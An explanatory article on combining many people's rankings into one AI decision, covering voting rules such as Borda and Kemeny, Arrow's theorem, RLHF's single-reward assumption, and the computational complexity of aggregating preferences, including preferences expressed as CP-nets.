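# Combining many people's rankings into one AI decision: limits of exact computation, sampling, and constraints

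## Rankings, profiles and voting rules

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. It grew out of elections and committees. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued over how to count votes in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern mathematical form in 1951. AI developers took it up much later, because one AI system often has to act for many people who want different things from it.

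For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four possible chatbot answers to each of several questions on which values differ. Fourteen of them ranked answers to the question of whether people should stop eating beef. Seven favoured an answer that listed environmental, health and ethical considerations and left the decision to the reader. Five favoured an answer that stressed personal freedom, one ranked those two equal first, and one favoured a defence of beef as cultural heritage. The answer telling people to stop was nobody's first choice. The chatbot still has to reply in such cases, although OpenAI concedes that no single default will satisfy everyone.

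Turning fourteen lists into one reply requires a procedure. In *CoVal*, a follow-up from the same company, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) averaged the positions that participants gave each answer and sorted the answers by those averages. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) sketch a procedure in which the system, while in use, generates many candidate answers, predicts how a representative set of people would rate each one, and returns the winner of the simulated vote. Both need a rule for combining many opinions into one result, and different rules can give different results from the same opinions.

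### From a list of voters to a distribution

An alternative is one of the options the group must choose among, and m is the number of alternatives. A ranking, or preference ordering, is one person's list of all the alternatives from best to worst. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, a ranking must place one of any two different alternatives above the other, must place A above C whenever it places A above B and B above C, and may not place any alternative above itself. A ranking doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one alternative to another, so a person who barely prefers A to B and a person who would be miserable with B can submit the same ranking.

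A profile is the collection of all the voters' rankings. A voting rule turns any profile into a winner or a collective ranking, sometimes with ties. It has to work for every profile because a designer usually has to choose the rule before knowing how people will rank the options.

Most voting rules are anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if any two voters swap their rankings. An anonymous rule needs only the number of voters who hold each possible ranking. Three alternatives allow six rankings (ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA), so a profile reduces to six counts, however many people voted. Dividing each count by the number of voters gives a probability distribution over rankings, in which each share is the chance that a voter picked at random holds that ranking. The shares do not record the size of the electorate, but the rules described below do not need it, since copying every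 voter ten times would leave their results unchanged.

Anonymity requires giving everyone's vote equal weight, a standard demand in a democracy. Conitzer and colleagues point out that an AI developer might have reasons to depart from it, for instance when some evaluators have more experience, or when several have influenced one another and so are not independent.

### One profile, three winners

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives. Each column of the table shows a group of voters with the same ranking.

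| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | A | B | C | C |
| Middle | B | C | C | A | B |
| Worst | C | B | A | B | A |

As a distribution, this profile puts 4/23 on each of ABC, ACB and CAB, 9/23 on BCA, 2/23 on CBA and nothing on BAC.

Plurality, the rule in many national elections, elects the alternative with the most first places. B has 9, A has 8 and C has 6, so B wins. Fourteen of the 23 voters ranked another alternative first, and their second choices don't affect the result.

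The Borda rule uses each voter's whole ranking, giving an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it. With three alternatives, that means 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. A gets 16 points from its eight first places and 4 from its second places, for a total of 20. B gets 18 + 6 = 24, and C gets 12 + 13 = 25. C wins, although it has the fewest first places. It also has the fewest last places, with 4 against 8 for B and 11 for A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. They also report the classic complaint that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The position averages of Hitzig and colleagues produce the same order as Borda, because with complete rankings a better average position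 always means a higher point total.

Elimination voting, also known as instant runoff, repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the next choice on each list. C goes out first, with 6 first places. Four of its supporters have A second and two have B second. This raises A to 12 and B to 11, so A wins, even though more voters put A last than any other alternative.

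So each of the three alternatives wins under some well-known rule, even though every vote is honest and correctly counted. The example was built to show this, and the rules often agree more on real profiles. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) compared the winning AI responses under plurality, Borda, a form of elimination voting and Arthur Copeland's rule, using juries whose members' moral outlooks came from a model of a particular period. When all the jurors came from the same period, the four rules agreed on the winner in 7 of 9 cases. Nine cases are few, but one would expect the rule to matter less when voters are more alike. Juries from different periods mostly chose different responses, so the choice of voters had more effect than the choice of rule in this comparison.

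### Comparing the alternatives two at a time

Condorcet compared alternatives in pairs. The next table shows how many voters prefer the row alternative to the column alternative.

| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 12 | 8 |
| B | 11 | – | 13 |
| C | 15 | 10 | – |

The pairwise margin of one alternative over another is the number of voters who prefer the first to the second, minus the number who prefer the second to the first. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7, the majority preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. They then give no consistent ranking of the three alternatives, even though every voter has one.

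A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in pairwise contests, and here there is none. In a series of two-way votes, whoever sets the order therefore picks the winner. If A meets B first, A survives and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B survives and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C survives and then loses to B. An AI system that compared candidate answers two at a time, keeping the better one each time, would have the same weakness.

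Several rules can pick a winner from the pairwise table even when it contains a cycle. The Copeland rule counts the contests that each alternative wins. Here each wins exactly one, so Copeland gives a three-way tie and needs a separate tie-break. The maximin rule elects the alternative whose worst margin across its contests is least bad. A's worst margin is −7, C's is −3 and B's is −1, so maximin elects B. Maximin produces a winner on these votes because it uses the size of the margins, which Copeland ignores.

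The table also contains the Borda scores, because each Borda point stands for one voter placing one alternative above another. C's row adds up to 15 + 10 = 25, B's to 24 and A's to 20, the same totals as before. Plurality and elimination voting need information that the table lacks. Suppose the four ACB voters switch to CAB and four of the nine BCA voters switch to BAC. C gains four votes against A from the first change and loses four from the second, and no other contest changes, so the pairwise table stays the same. But C now has 10 first places, B has 9 and A has 4. Plurality therefore elects C instead of B, and elimination voting, which had elected A, removes A and elects B by 13 to 10. Two populations can thus have identical pairwise tables but different winners under these two rules, so a developer who collects only comparisons between two answers at a time cannot apply them.

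Even when a Condorcet winner exists, people disagree about whether it should be elected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a profile of 21 voters and four candidates in which one candidate beats every other head to head, but beats its closest rival by only 11 to 10. That rival wins its other contests by larger margins, so the Borda count elects it instead. Philosophers and mathematicians still defend both choices.

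### What Arrow proved

With so many rules giving so many results, it is natural to look for the one rule that does everything right. Arrow turned the search around. Instead of testing rules one by one, he wrote down conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) has five, and it concerns procedures that turn a profile, in which voters may also declare ties, into a collective preference:

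- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows whatever the others want.
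- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two alternatives depends only on how the voters order those two.

Arrow's theorem states that if there are more than two alternatives, and a finite number of voters, no procedure satisfies all five.

Each of the familiar procedures fails at least one of the five conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails only social ordering, as the cycle among the 23 voters shows, and copying one person's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. Borda fails independence. If two of the nine BCA voters in the original profile switch to BAC, no one has changed their mind about B and C, and 13 voters still prefer B while 10 prefer C. But C falls from 25 points to 23 and A rises from 20 to 22, so B, still at 24, now ranks above C.

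The same change shows a second limit, which is that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. Suppose those two voters really hold the ranking BCA but report BAC. Their favourite, B, then wins instead of C, which would have won if they had reported honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the problem extends beyond Borda. As Conitzer and colleagues put it, every reasonable voting rule will sometimes give people a reason to misreport. The calculations with the 23 voters assume that the rankings are sincere.

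Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more alternatives, no rule has every desirable property, so a designer has to give something up, though the theorem does not determine what. Arrow described the conditions as value judgments and recognised that they are not always desirable. A designer could give up unrestricted domain when certain preferences are known in advance not to occur. For example, Condorcet cycles cannot arise if all voters' preferences line up along a single scale, with each voter liking options less the further they lie from a favourite point. Loosening the social ordering condition helps little. Gibbard showed that if only the strict part of the collective preference has to be consistent, the remaining procedures give each member of some group a veto, with a dictator being the case where the group has one member. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that a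 procedure for combining rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictators and vetoes. Borda does this, and the loss seems modest because voters' opinions of A are some evidence of how they see B and C.

Another way to get around Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings. Arrow excluded strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Grades or numerical ratings can avoid the theorem, but with numerical ratings the designer has to decide whether one person's 7 means the same as another's.

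Arrow's theorem does not imply that all rules are equally bad. It shows that every rule breaks some condition on some profile, but not how often this happens, how much harm it does, or how the rules compare on other properties. For example, plurality can elect an alternative that loses every pairwise contest. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, A wins with 8 first places out of 21 although both rivals beat it by 13 to 8. Borda can never elect such an alternative, because one that loses every contest gets less than half the votes in each, so its score is below average and some other alternative scores higher. Felsenthal (2010) examined 17 procedures and judged Copeland's and Kemeny's the most desirable for electing a single candidate. Kemeny's procedure picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' own. This is one scholar's weighing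 of the defects, and the three-way tie above shows that a highly rated rule can still fail to pick a single winner, but the comparison is reasoned and Arrow's theorem gives no grounds for dismissing it.

The theorem rules out a collective will that behaves in every case like the will of a single rational person, but a group can decide fairly without one. The theorem is therefore too weak to support the argument against democracy that has also been based on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the political scientist William Riker the view that the theorem shows government by the will of the people to be an incoherent illusion.

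### Correcting errors or settling a disagreement

The choice of rule also depends on what the votes are for. If the 23 voters are trying to find out which of three summaries of a document contains the fewest mistakes, there is a right answer, each vote is an imperfect estimate of it, and disagreement comes from error. If they are instead choosing one of three policies that will bind them all, there may be no right answer apart from what they want, and they disagree because their interests or values conflict.

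In the first case, we can use probability theory to estimate how likely each majority is to be right. Assume that a voter comparing two summaries picks the better one with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and that there was no reason beforehand to favour either summary. Then the odds that the majority is right are (0.6/0.4) raised to the power of the margin. These odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B, which has a margin of 1, about 3.4 to 1 for B over C, and about 17 to 1 for C over A. Since the true order cannot be circular, at least one of these majorities must be wrong, probably the weakest. Setting aside A over B leaves the order B, C, A. This calculation treats each pair separately, whereas a full model would evaluate whole rankings. Conitzer and colleagues obtain the same order by the ranked pairs method, which drops the weakest majority in a cycle. More voters would also help,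 because independent errors tend to cancel out.

None of this applies to the policy choice. Twelve people really do prefer A to B, so there is no error to correct. Asking another thousand people would measure the split more precisely but would not reduce it. The group needs a rule that its members can accept as fair. Whether that rule should choose the broadly tolerable C or an alternative with more devoted supporters is a question about values.

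Much AI training has assumed the first case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of adjusting a chatbot to people's judgments, developers fit a reward model, a function that gives every possible output a single score. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the method assumes that everyone's answers reflect one true reward, apart from noise. Halpern and colleagues observe that this makes the people giving judgments interchangeable. The method has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree. Where they disagree, the fitting procedure settles the conflict in a way that nobody openly chose.

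Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* that comparisons of two alternatives at a time cannot reveal which case applies. Imagine one population in which half the people hold the ranking ABC and half hold CBA, and another in which everyone orders the three at random. The first has two firm camps and the second has no opinion, yet every pairwise contest in both ends 50 to 50. Asking people for their favourite of the three would distinguish the populations, because nobody in the first would name B, while about a third of the second would. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that several standard measures of disagreement require information about sets of three alternatives, so they cannot be computed from pairwise answers, however many are collected.

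One can also ask people what kind of question they think they are answering, as was done with those who ranked the answers about beef. Ten of the fourteen thought the correct answer depends on a person's values or culture, one thought there was a single correct answer, and the other three were unsure or thought it depended on something else. This fits what Hitzig and colleagues observed, that people judging responses on value-sensitive subjects rarely judge correctness alone. They also weigh, for example, neutrality against guidance or caution against helpfulness. Many real questions involve both facts and values, though. How much beef production adds to emissions is a matter of fact, but how much that should count against a family's traditions is a matter of values. A larger and better-informed group should come closer to the truth on the factual part.

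## What the number of possible orderings does and does not make hard

The number of possible rankings of m alternatives is m × (m − 1) × … × 1, written m! (m factorial), because any of the m can come first, any of the remaining m − 1 second, and so on. Five alternatives allow 120 rankings, ten allow 3,628,800, and twenty allow about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer that went through a billion rankings a second would need about 77 years for twenty alternatives.

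Numbers of this size have led to the argument that exact aggregation is intractable. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, make it while describing a system for self-driving cars, which they based on 18 million comparisons of accident scenarios by 1.3 million visitors to a website called Moral Machine. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

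1. An anonymous voting rule takes as its input the share of voters who hold each possible ranking.
2. With m alternatives, the full list of shares has m! entries.
3. Anyone applying the rule has to write out the full list first.
4. Nobody can write out m! numbers when m is large, so nobody can apply the rule exactly.

They add that under some models of preference, even one entry of the list may be hard to compute.

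Steps 1 and 2 are true by definition. Step 4 follows from the others, but only for large m, and m is often small. The people who ranked four chatbot answers for OpenAI had 24 possible rankings, and the car in the opening example of Noothigattu and colleagues can only stay on course or swerve, which allows two rankings. The argument fails at step 3 because most rules need much less than the full list. People can also easily confuse the size of the list with the difficulty of finding the best of m! collective rankings or of computing the probability of a single ranking.

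### Writing out the profile

If people submit their own rankings, the profile can't contain more different rankings than there are voters. When 1,000 people rank twenty alternatives, at most 1,000 of the 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings have a nonzero share of the voters, and the whole profile fits in a file of 20,000 entries.

The length of the list matters more when the rankings come from a fitted model. In a random utility model, each alternative has a score, and the model produces a ranking by adding random noise to the scores and sorting the results. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which Noothigattu and colleagues use, draws the noise for each alternative independently from a normal distribution. All m! rankings of m alternatives then have a nonzero probability, so the full list for twenty alternatives is too long to write out.

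But Borda, Copeland and maximin need only the pairwise table. Everyone who does not prefer A to B prefers B to A, so one number per pair is enough. For m alternatives, that is m(m − 1)/2 numbers, or 45 for ten alternatives and 190 for twenty. Each number can be calculated directly from the model. With the amount of noise that Noothigattu and colleagues assume, the share of voters who prefer A to B is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of A's score minus B's. If A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, then 69% prefer A to B, 69% prefer B to C and 84% prefer A to C. An alternative's average Borda points per voter are the sum of its pairwise shares, which gives 1.53 for A, 1 for B and 0.47 for C without calculating the probability of any complete ranking.

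Even with a separate model for each of the 1.3 million visitors, twenty alternatives would take about 248 million such calculations, which a computer can do in seconds. A car whose brakes have failed has to decide faster than that, which is a reason to condense the models into one summary model in advance. This reason doesn't depend on the factorial growth in the number of possible orderings.

Elimination voting needs more than the pairwise table, because the votes an alternative receives in each round depend on which others have already been eliminated. For twenty alternatives, a table covering every possible set of survivors would have about ten million entries. But anyone who has the ballots can instead recount them after each elimination, at most 19 times.

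### Searching for the best collective ranking

A rule that returns a whole ranking has m! possible answers, but a large number of possible answers does not by itself make a problem hard. Sorting twenty numbers also selects one of 2.4 × 10^18 orders, yet merge sort never needs more than 69 comparisons. A well-chosen comparison rules out about half of the remaining orders.

The Borda rule can be stated as a search through all m! rankings for the one whose positions are closest to the voters' own, where distance is the sum of the squared differences in position. For the 23 voters, the ranking CBA has a total distance of 82, BCA has 84, and the other four have between 90 and 102. CBA is also the order of the Borda scores, because the distance is a sum of separate terms, one for the position of each alternative, and sorting the alternatives by their average position always minimizes that sum.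 The best ranking can therefore be found by sorting, without trying all the rankings.

Kemeny's rule searches the same m! rankings for the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements. This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no fast general method is known. The two searches differ because Kemeny's measure counts pairs, so the disagreement added by placing an alternative in a given position depends on where the other alternatives go. Sorting by majority vote can't replace the search, because sorting requires comparisons that never form a cycle, and the majorities among the 23 voters do form one.

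### Computing the probability of one ranking

How hard it is to compute the probability of one ranking depends on the noise. In the Plackett–Luce model, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell-shaped curve, and the probability is a short product, with only 19 fractions for 20 alternatives. Each alternative has a positive weight, and its chance of coming first is its weight divided by the total. The same rule then applies to the alternatives that remain. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking ABC has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

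No such formula exists for normal noise. Labo (2024), in *Rank Distributions for Independent Normals with a Single Outlier*, writes the probability as nested integrals, one for each alternative, and reports that published applications generally stop at four alternatives. Even an exact formula may not help. One exists for gamma noise, but its number of terms grows exponentially with the number of alternatives.

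The limit of four reflects past practice more than the difficulty of the problem. Ridgway (2014), in *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension*, observes that integrals of this general kind are easy to compute by recursion when each variable is correlated only with its neighbours. Independent noise gives this structure because the gap between third and fourth place, for example, shares an alternative only with the gaps just above and below it. The calculation can therefore start at the bottom of the ranking. For every possible noisy score of the second-to-last alternative, it finds the chance that the last one falls below that score. It then uses the result to do the same for the alternative above, and continues to the top. Every step is an integral over a single variable, so on a grid of 1,000 possible scores, twenty alternatives take some tens of thousands of arithmetic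 operations.

Ridgway estimated the probabilities by simulation, for rankings of 10 and 40 alternatives, and found that a method that repeatedly discards unpromising samples and copies promising ones was less noisy than the usual one. Simulation is most useful when the noise is correlated, for example because people who like one vegetarian dish tend to like another. The recursion then no longer applies directly, and splitting the integral into pieces where it does can again produce a factorial number of them. Noothigattu and colleagues assume independent noise, so their worry that a single probability may be hard to compute is overstated for their model. Besides, such probabilities matter mainly for fitting a model to people's complete rankings, and the pairwise rules don't use them once the model is fitted.

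### Alternatives built from features

Alternatives are often combinations of smaller choices, so the list of them can be very long. On the day of the 2012 presidential election, Californians also voted on eleven referendums, which together had 2^11 = 2,048 possible outcomes. With p yes-or-no features, there are 2^p alternatives. Ten features give 1,024 alternatives, which can be ranked in 1,024! ways, a number with 2,640 digits.

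With ten features, the pairwise table has 523,776 entries, which a computer could still handle. The limit is how many comparisons voters can make, since each would need roughly 8,800 to sort 1,024 alternatives two at a time. With thirty features, the table also becomes too large, because there are more than a billion alternatives and about 5.8 × 10^17 pairs.

No notation can describe every possible ranking briefly, because there are more rankings than short descriptions, as Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) explain in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*. A compact notation can only cover preferences that have some regularity, such as a taste in wine that depends on the food but not on the dessert.

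### Conditional preference networks

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, use this kind of regularity. To build one, a person lists, for each feature, the other features that affect their preference about it. These are called the feature's parents. The person then states which value of the feature they prefer for every combination of the parents' values, all else being equal.

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, give the example of a dinner with a soup and a wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine to red with fish soup, and red wine to white with vegetable soup. Soup is the parent of wine. The two wine statements put fish soup with white above fish soup with red, and vegetable soup with red above vegetable soup with white. The soup statement applies to dinners with the same wine, so it puts fish soup with red above vegetable soup with red.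 Together they leave just one of the 24 possible rankings:

fish and white > fish and red > vegetable and red > vegetable and white

With ten yes-or-no features that have at most two parents each, a CP-net contains at most 40 statements. If no feature depends on itself through a chain of parents, one can also find the best alternative quickly by setting the features without parents to their preferred values, then the features that depend on them, and so on, handling each feature once. If the kitchen has run out of fish soup, the same procedure starts from vegetable soup and chooses red wine.

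CP-nets are compact, but they cannot express trade-offs. Suppose a diner prefers a window table to one by the door and cake to fruit, and neither preference depends on the other. The network does not determine whether a window table with fruit is better than a table by the door with cake.

CP-nets also give parent variables priority over their children. In the soup example, fish soup with the wrong wine has to rank above vegetable soup with the right one. To represent a diner who minds a mismatch most, the network would need the soup preference to depend on the wine as well as the wine preference on the soup. Some networks with such loops are consistent and others are not, and it is hard in general to tell which. Indifference can also cause contradictions. If the diner likes both soups equally with the same wine but keeps the two wine preferences, the statements imply that fish soup with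 white wine is better than itself.

Comparing two alternatives can be much harder than finding the best one. The comparison may require finding a long chain of improvements, each changing a single feature, that leads from one alternative to the other. Lukasiewicz and Malizia prove that the comparison is NP-hard even when no feature has more than three parents, although it is fast when the network is a tree. This matters whenever the ideal option is unavailable and a system must choose between two imperfect ones.

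### Combining several CP-nets

One way to combine several people's CP-nets is to count each network's preference between two alternatives as a vote. Lukasiewicz and Malizia worked out how hard this is to compute for networks without loops and with a limited number of paths between features. They considered unanimity, where the group prefers X to Y only if everyone does, and majority, where more than half must prefer X.

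| Question | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Does the group prefer X to Y? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is X unbeaten? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Does any unbeaten alternative exist? | always yes | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does X beat every other alternative? | fast | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does any alternative beat every other? | fast | Π₂ᵖ-hard |

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, and co-NP-complete problems are the hardest for which a "no" answer can. Researchers believe that the classes Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are harder still, since even checking a proposed answer can require solving an NP-type problem. The last two questions can be answered quickly under unanimity because an alternative can beat every other one only if it is everyone's favourite, and each person's favourite is easy to find.

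With twenty listed alternatives, 190 pairwise vote counts are enough to determine whether there is a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other by majority. When voters' preferences are given as CP-nets, the same question is Π₂ᵖ-hard even with only three voters, so the difficulty doesn't depend on having a large electorate. Part of the contrast arises because computer scientists measure difficulty relative to the length of the input. A full list of 2^p alternatives is so long that even a slow method counts as fast relative to it.

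A less demanding approach is to vote on one feature at a time, announcing each result before the next vote. This can produce very bad results when the features depend on each other. Suppose a town with three voters decides first whether to build a pool and then whether to build a library.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | pool only | library only | both |
| Second | neither | neither | neither |
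| Third | library only | both | pool only |
| Worst | both | pool only | library only |

Voters 1 and 3 vote for the pool, each hoping for their favourite outcome. With the pool approved, voters 2 and 3 vote for the library, so the town builds both. Yet "neither" would have beaten each of the other three outcomes by two votes to one. Lukasiewicz and Malizia describe a condition that avoids such paradoxes: the features can be put in one order such that nobody's preference on an earlier feature depends on a later one. No such order exists here, because voter 3 wants both buildings or neither. The condition is hard to meet, since it fails if just one diner chooses food to suit the wine and another chooses wine to suit the food.

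A different approach is to merge the networks into a single CP-net. Ali, Yang and Zilles (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, look for the merged network that disagrees least with the originals, counting only pairs of alternatives that differ in one feature. Every complete CP-net orders all such pairs, and reading off the order is fast. But the best merged network can be too large to write down. Suppose 21 voters each let a different feature decide what they want for a 22nd. Together they make 42 statements about that feature, but the majority view on it depends on all 21 other features, so the merged table needs 2^21 rows, or about two million. Ali and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of voters, finding the best merged network takes only linear time.

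For larger groups, one approximation is to adopt the voter's network that disagrees least with the others. This never gives more than twice the minimum number of disagreements. In general, no method that picks one voter's network can guarantee better, but the factor falls to 4/3 if the voters' preferences depend on entirely separate features and meet a symmetry condition.

Their improved algorithm takes only the set of parents from each voter's network, computes the best table for each set, and keeps the best of these tables. Suppose four diners each want dessert with only one of the four combinations of soup and wine, and each diner has a different combination. Three of the four would skip dessert for any given combination, so the best merged table is "never dessert", with four disagreements. The improved algorithm finds this table, while adopting any one diner's table gives six disagreements.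 It runs in polynomial time and never does worse than adopting a voter's network. Ali and colleagues know of no case where its result has more than 4/3 of the minimum number of disagreements, but whether such a case exists is an open question. All these factors cover only disagreements about alternatives that differ in one feature, so they don't limit how often the merged network misjudges alternatives that differ in several.

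### Alternatives that nobody can list

Written answers rarely break down into a few features, and an AI system can produce practically endless versions of them. The Habermas machine, which drafts statements of common ground for discussion groups, samples 16 statements from a language model and keeps the winner of a simulated vote. It does this four times, and the group then votes on the four winners. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) ask how many samples are enough to adequately represent all the statements the model could have written.

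Their standard gives each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group of 30% can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of what the model would write. The number of samples and questions to voters needed to find a statement that no group can block, up to a tolerance ε, grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance about quadruples the work. It does not depend on the number of possible statements. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

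The guarantee's value depends on the model that writes the statements. If the model writes a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and an insult to a minority once, even a minority of 2% can block the insult. If it writes mostly insults, the same minority loses that power, because the veto depends on how often the model writes something better. Chooi and colleagues therefore require a source of statements that voters broadly accept, and the group has to agree on that source before voting.

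## The Kemeny rule and the cost of computing it exactly

The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, picks the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the voters' rankings. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives that they put in opposite orders. ABC and BCA are at distance 2, because they disagree about A and B and about A and C, but agree about B and C. This distance equals the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn one ranking into the other. Several rankings can tie for the smallest total distance.

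This calculation needs only the pairwise table. For each pair, a ranking disagrees with at least as many voters as the smaller side has. For the 23 voters the smaller sides are 11, 10 and 8, so every ranking has at least 29 disagreements. Each majority that a ranking overrides adds its margin to the 29. The majorities are A over B by 1, B over C by 3 and C over A by 7.

| Ranking | Majorities overridden | Sum of their margins | Total disagreements |
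|---|---|---|---|
| BCA | A over B | 1 | 30 |
| CAB | B over C | 3 | 32 |
| CBA | A over B, B over C | 4 | 33 |
| ABC | C over A | 7 | 36 |
| BAC | A over B, C over A | 8 | 37 |
| ACB | B over C, C over A | 10 | 39 |

The Kemeny ranking is BCA, so B wins, as it did under plurality and maximin.

### Why people want it

In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) studied how to merge the results of several search engines. They report that Kemeny's rule is essentially the only one that satisfies neutrality, consistency and the Condorcet property. Neutrality means that the names of the alternatives don't matter. Consistency means that if two separate groups arrive at the same ranking, the combined group does too. Kemeny's rule is consistent because the combined group's total distance is the sum of the two groups' totals, so a ranking that minimizes both totals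 also minimizes their sum.

The Condorcet property ensures that a Condorcet winner comes first. If a ranking placed the winner lower, moving it to the top would remove some overridden majorities and create none. Likewise, if a majority prefers each alternative in one group to each alternative in another, the Kemeny ranking puts the whole first group above the second. Dwork and colleagues valued this as a defence against spam, since a page that fools only a minority of the search engines can't rise above pages that the majority consistently prefer. Borda is neutral and consistent, but it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

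The rule also has a statistical justification when a correct ranking exists. Suppose each voter judges each pair independently, is right with probability 0.6, and starts again if the judgments form a cycle. Each disagreement over a pair between a voter's ranking and the correct one multiplies the probability of that vote by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The ranking with the fewest total disagreements therefore makes the observed votes most probable, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, the 23 votes give BCA a 52% probability of being correct and CAB, the runner-up, 23%.

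The most probable ranking does not always start with the alternative most likely to be the best. If voters judge a pair correctly 60% of the time, B is best with probability 55% and C with probability 39%. If they are correct only 52% of the time, BCA is still the most probable ranking, but C is slightly more likely than B to be the best alternative, by 38% to 36%, because C comes first in two fairly likely rankings, while B comes first in one likely ranking and one unlikely one. Someone who needs only a single answer from very unreliable voters should therefore choose C, the Borda winner.

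Arrow's theorem applies to Kemeny's rule, which violates the independence condition. If all 23 voters moved C to the bottom of their lists but kept their own order of A and B, the Kemeny ranking would become ABC, with A above B instead of below it.

### Removing cycles as cheaply as possible

The majorities form a graph with an arrow, or arc, from each alternative to every alternative it beats, labelled with the margin. A ranking corresponds to a graph without cycles. Finding the Kemeny ranking therefore means finding the set of arcs with the smallest total margin whose reversal leaves no cycles. This is the weighted feedback arc set problem. The graph for the 23 voters has only one cycle, and reversing its weakest arc, A over B, solves the problem.

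Overlapping cycles make it harder. Suppose four alternatives have these majorities:

| Majority | Margin |
|---|---|
| B over C | 7 |
| B over D | 7 |
| A over B | 5 |
| C over A | 3 |
| D over A | 3 |
| C over D | 1 |

A, B and C form a cycle, and so do A, B and D. Reversing the weakest arc in each cycle gives ABCD, with a total reversed weight of 3 + 3 = 6. But both cycles contain the arc from A to B, and reversing that arc alone gives BCDA, with a reversed weight of only 5. The ranked pairs method, which produced the same order as Kemeny for the 23 voters, elects A here, while Kemeny elects B. With dozens of alternatives, thousands of cycles can overlap, and whether an arc is worth reversing depends on which others are reversed.

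Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, cites a theorem that any set of pairwise margins can be produced by some group of voters, provided the margins are all odd or all even. Every feedback arc set problem can therefore be rewritten as an election, so a fast method for computing Kemeny rankings would also solve feedback arc set problems quickly.

This kind of translation is called a reduction, and it is used to define NP-hardness. Someone who claims that a ranking exists with a total margin of at most 100 can prove it by presenting the ranking, since anyone can add up the margins. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has such an easily checked proof. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in NP. Here, "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's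 length. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

It is easy to check that a ranking meets a given total, but harder to check that it is the best possible, because that requires showing that no other ranking has a lower total. A developer who is told that a ranking is optimal generally has no quick way to confirm it.

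### How few voters are enough

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, showed that determining the winner under a rule proposed by Lewis Carroll can be NP-hard. They also suggested that any fair voting scheme must require excessive computation in the worst case. If "fair" means having the three properties that single out Kemeny's rule, this follows from the hardness of computing that rule, a result Peters also credits to them. But a designer willing to give up one of those properties can use Borda or Copeland, which are both fast to compute.

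The early proof that the Kemeny rule is hard to compute used even margins, which require an even number of voters. With an odd number, no two alternatives can tie, so every pair has an arc between them. Graphs of this kind are called tournaments. Whether the problem is hard on tournaments was an open question from 1992 until 2006, when Noga Alon proved that it is. Vincent Conitzer found a more explicit proof the same year.

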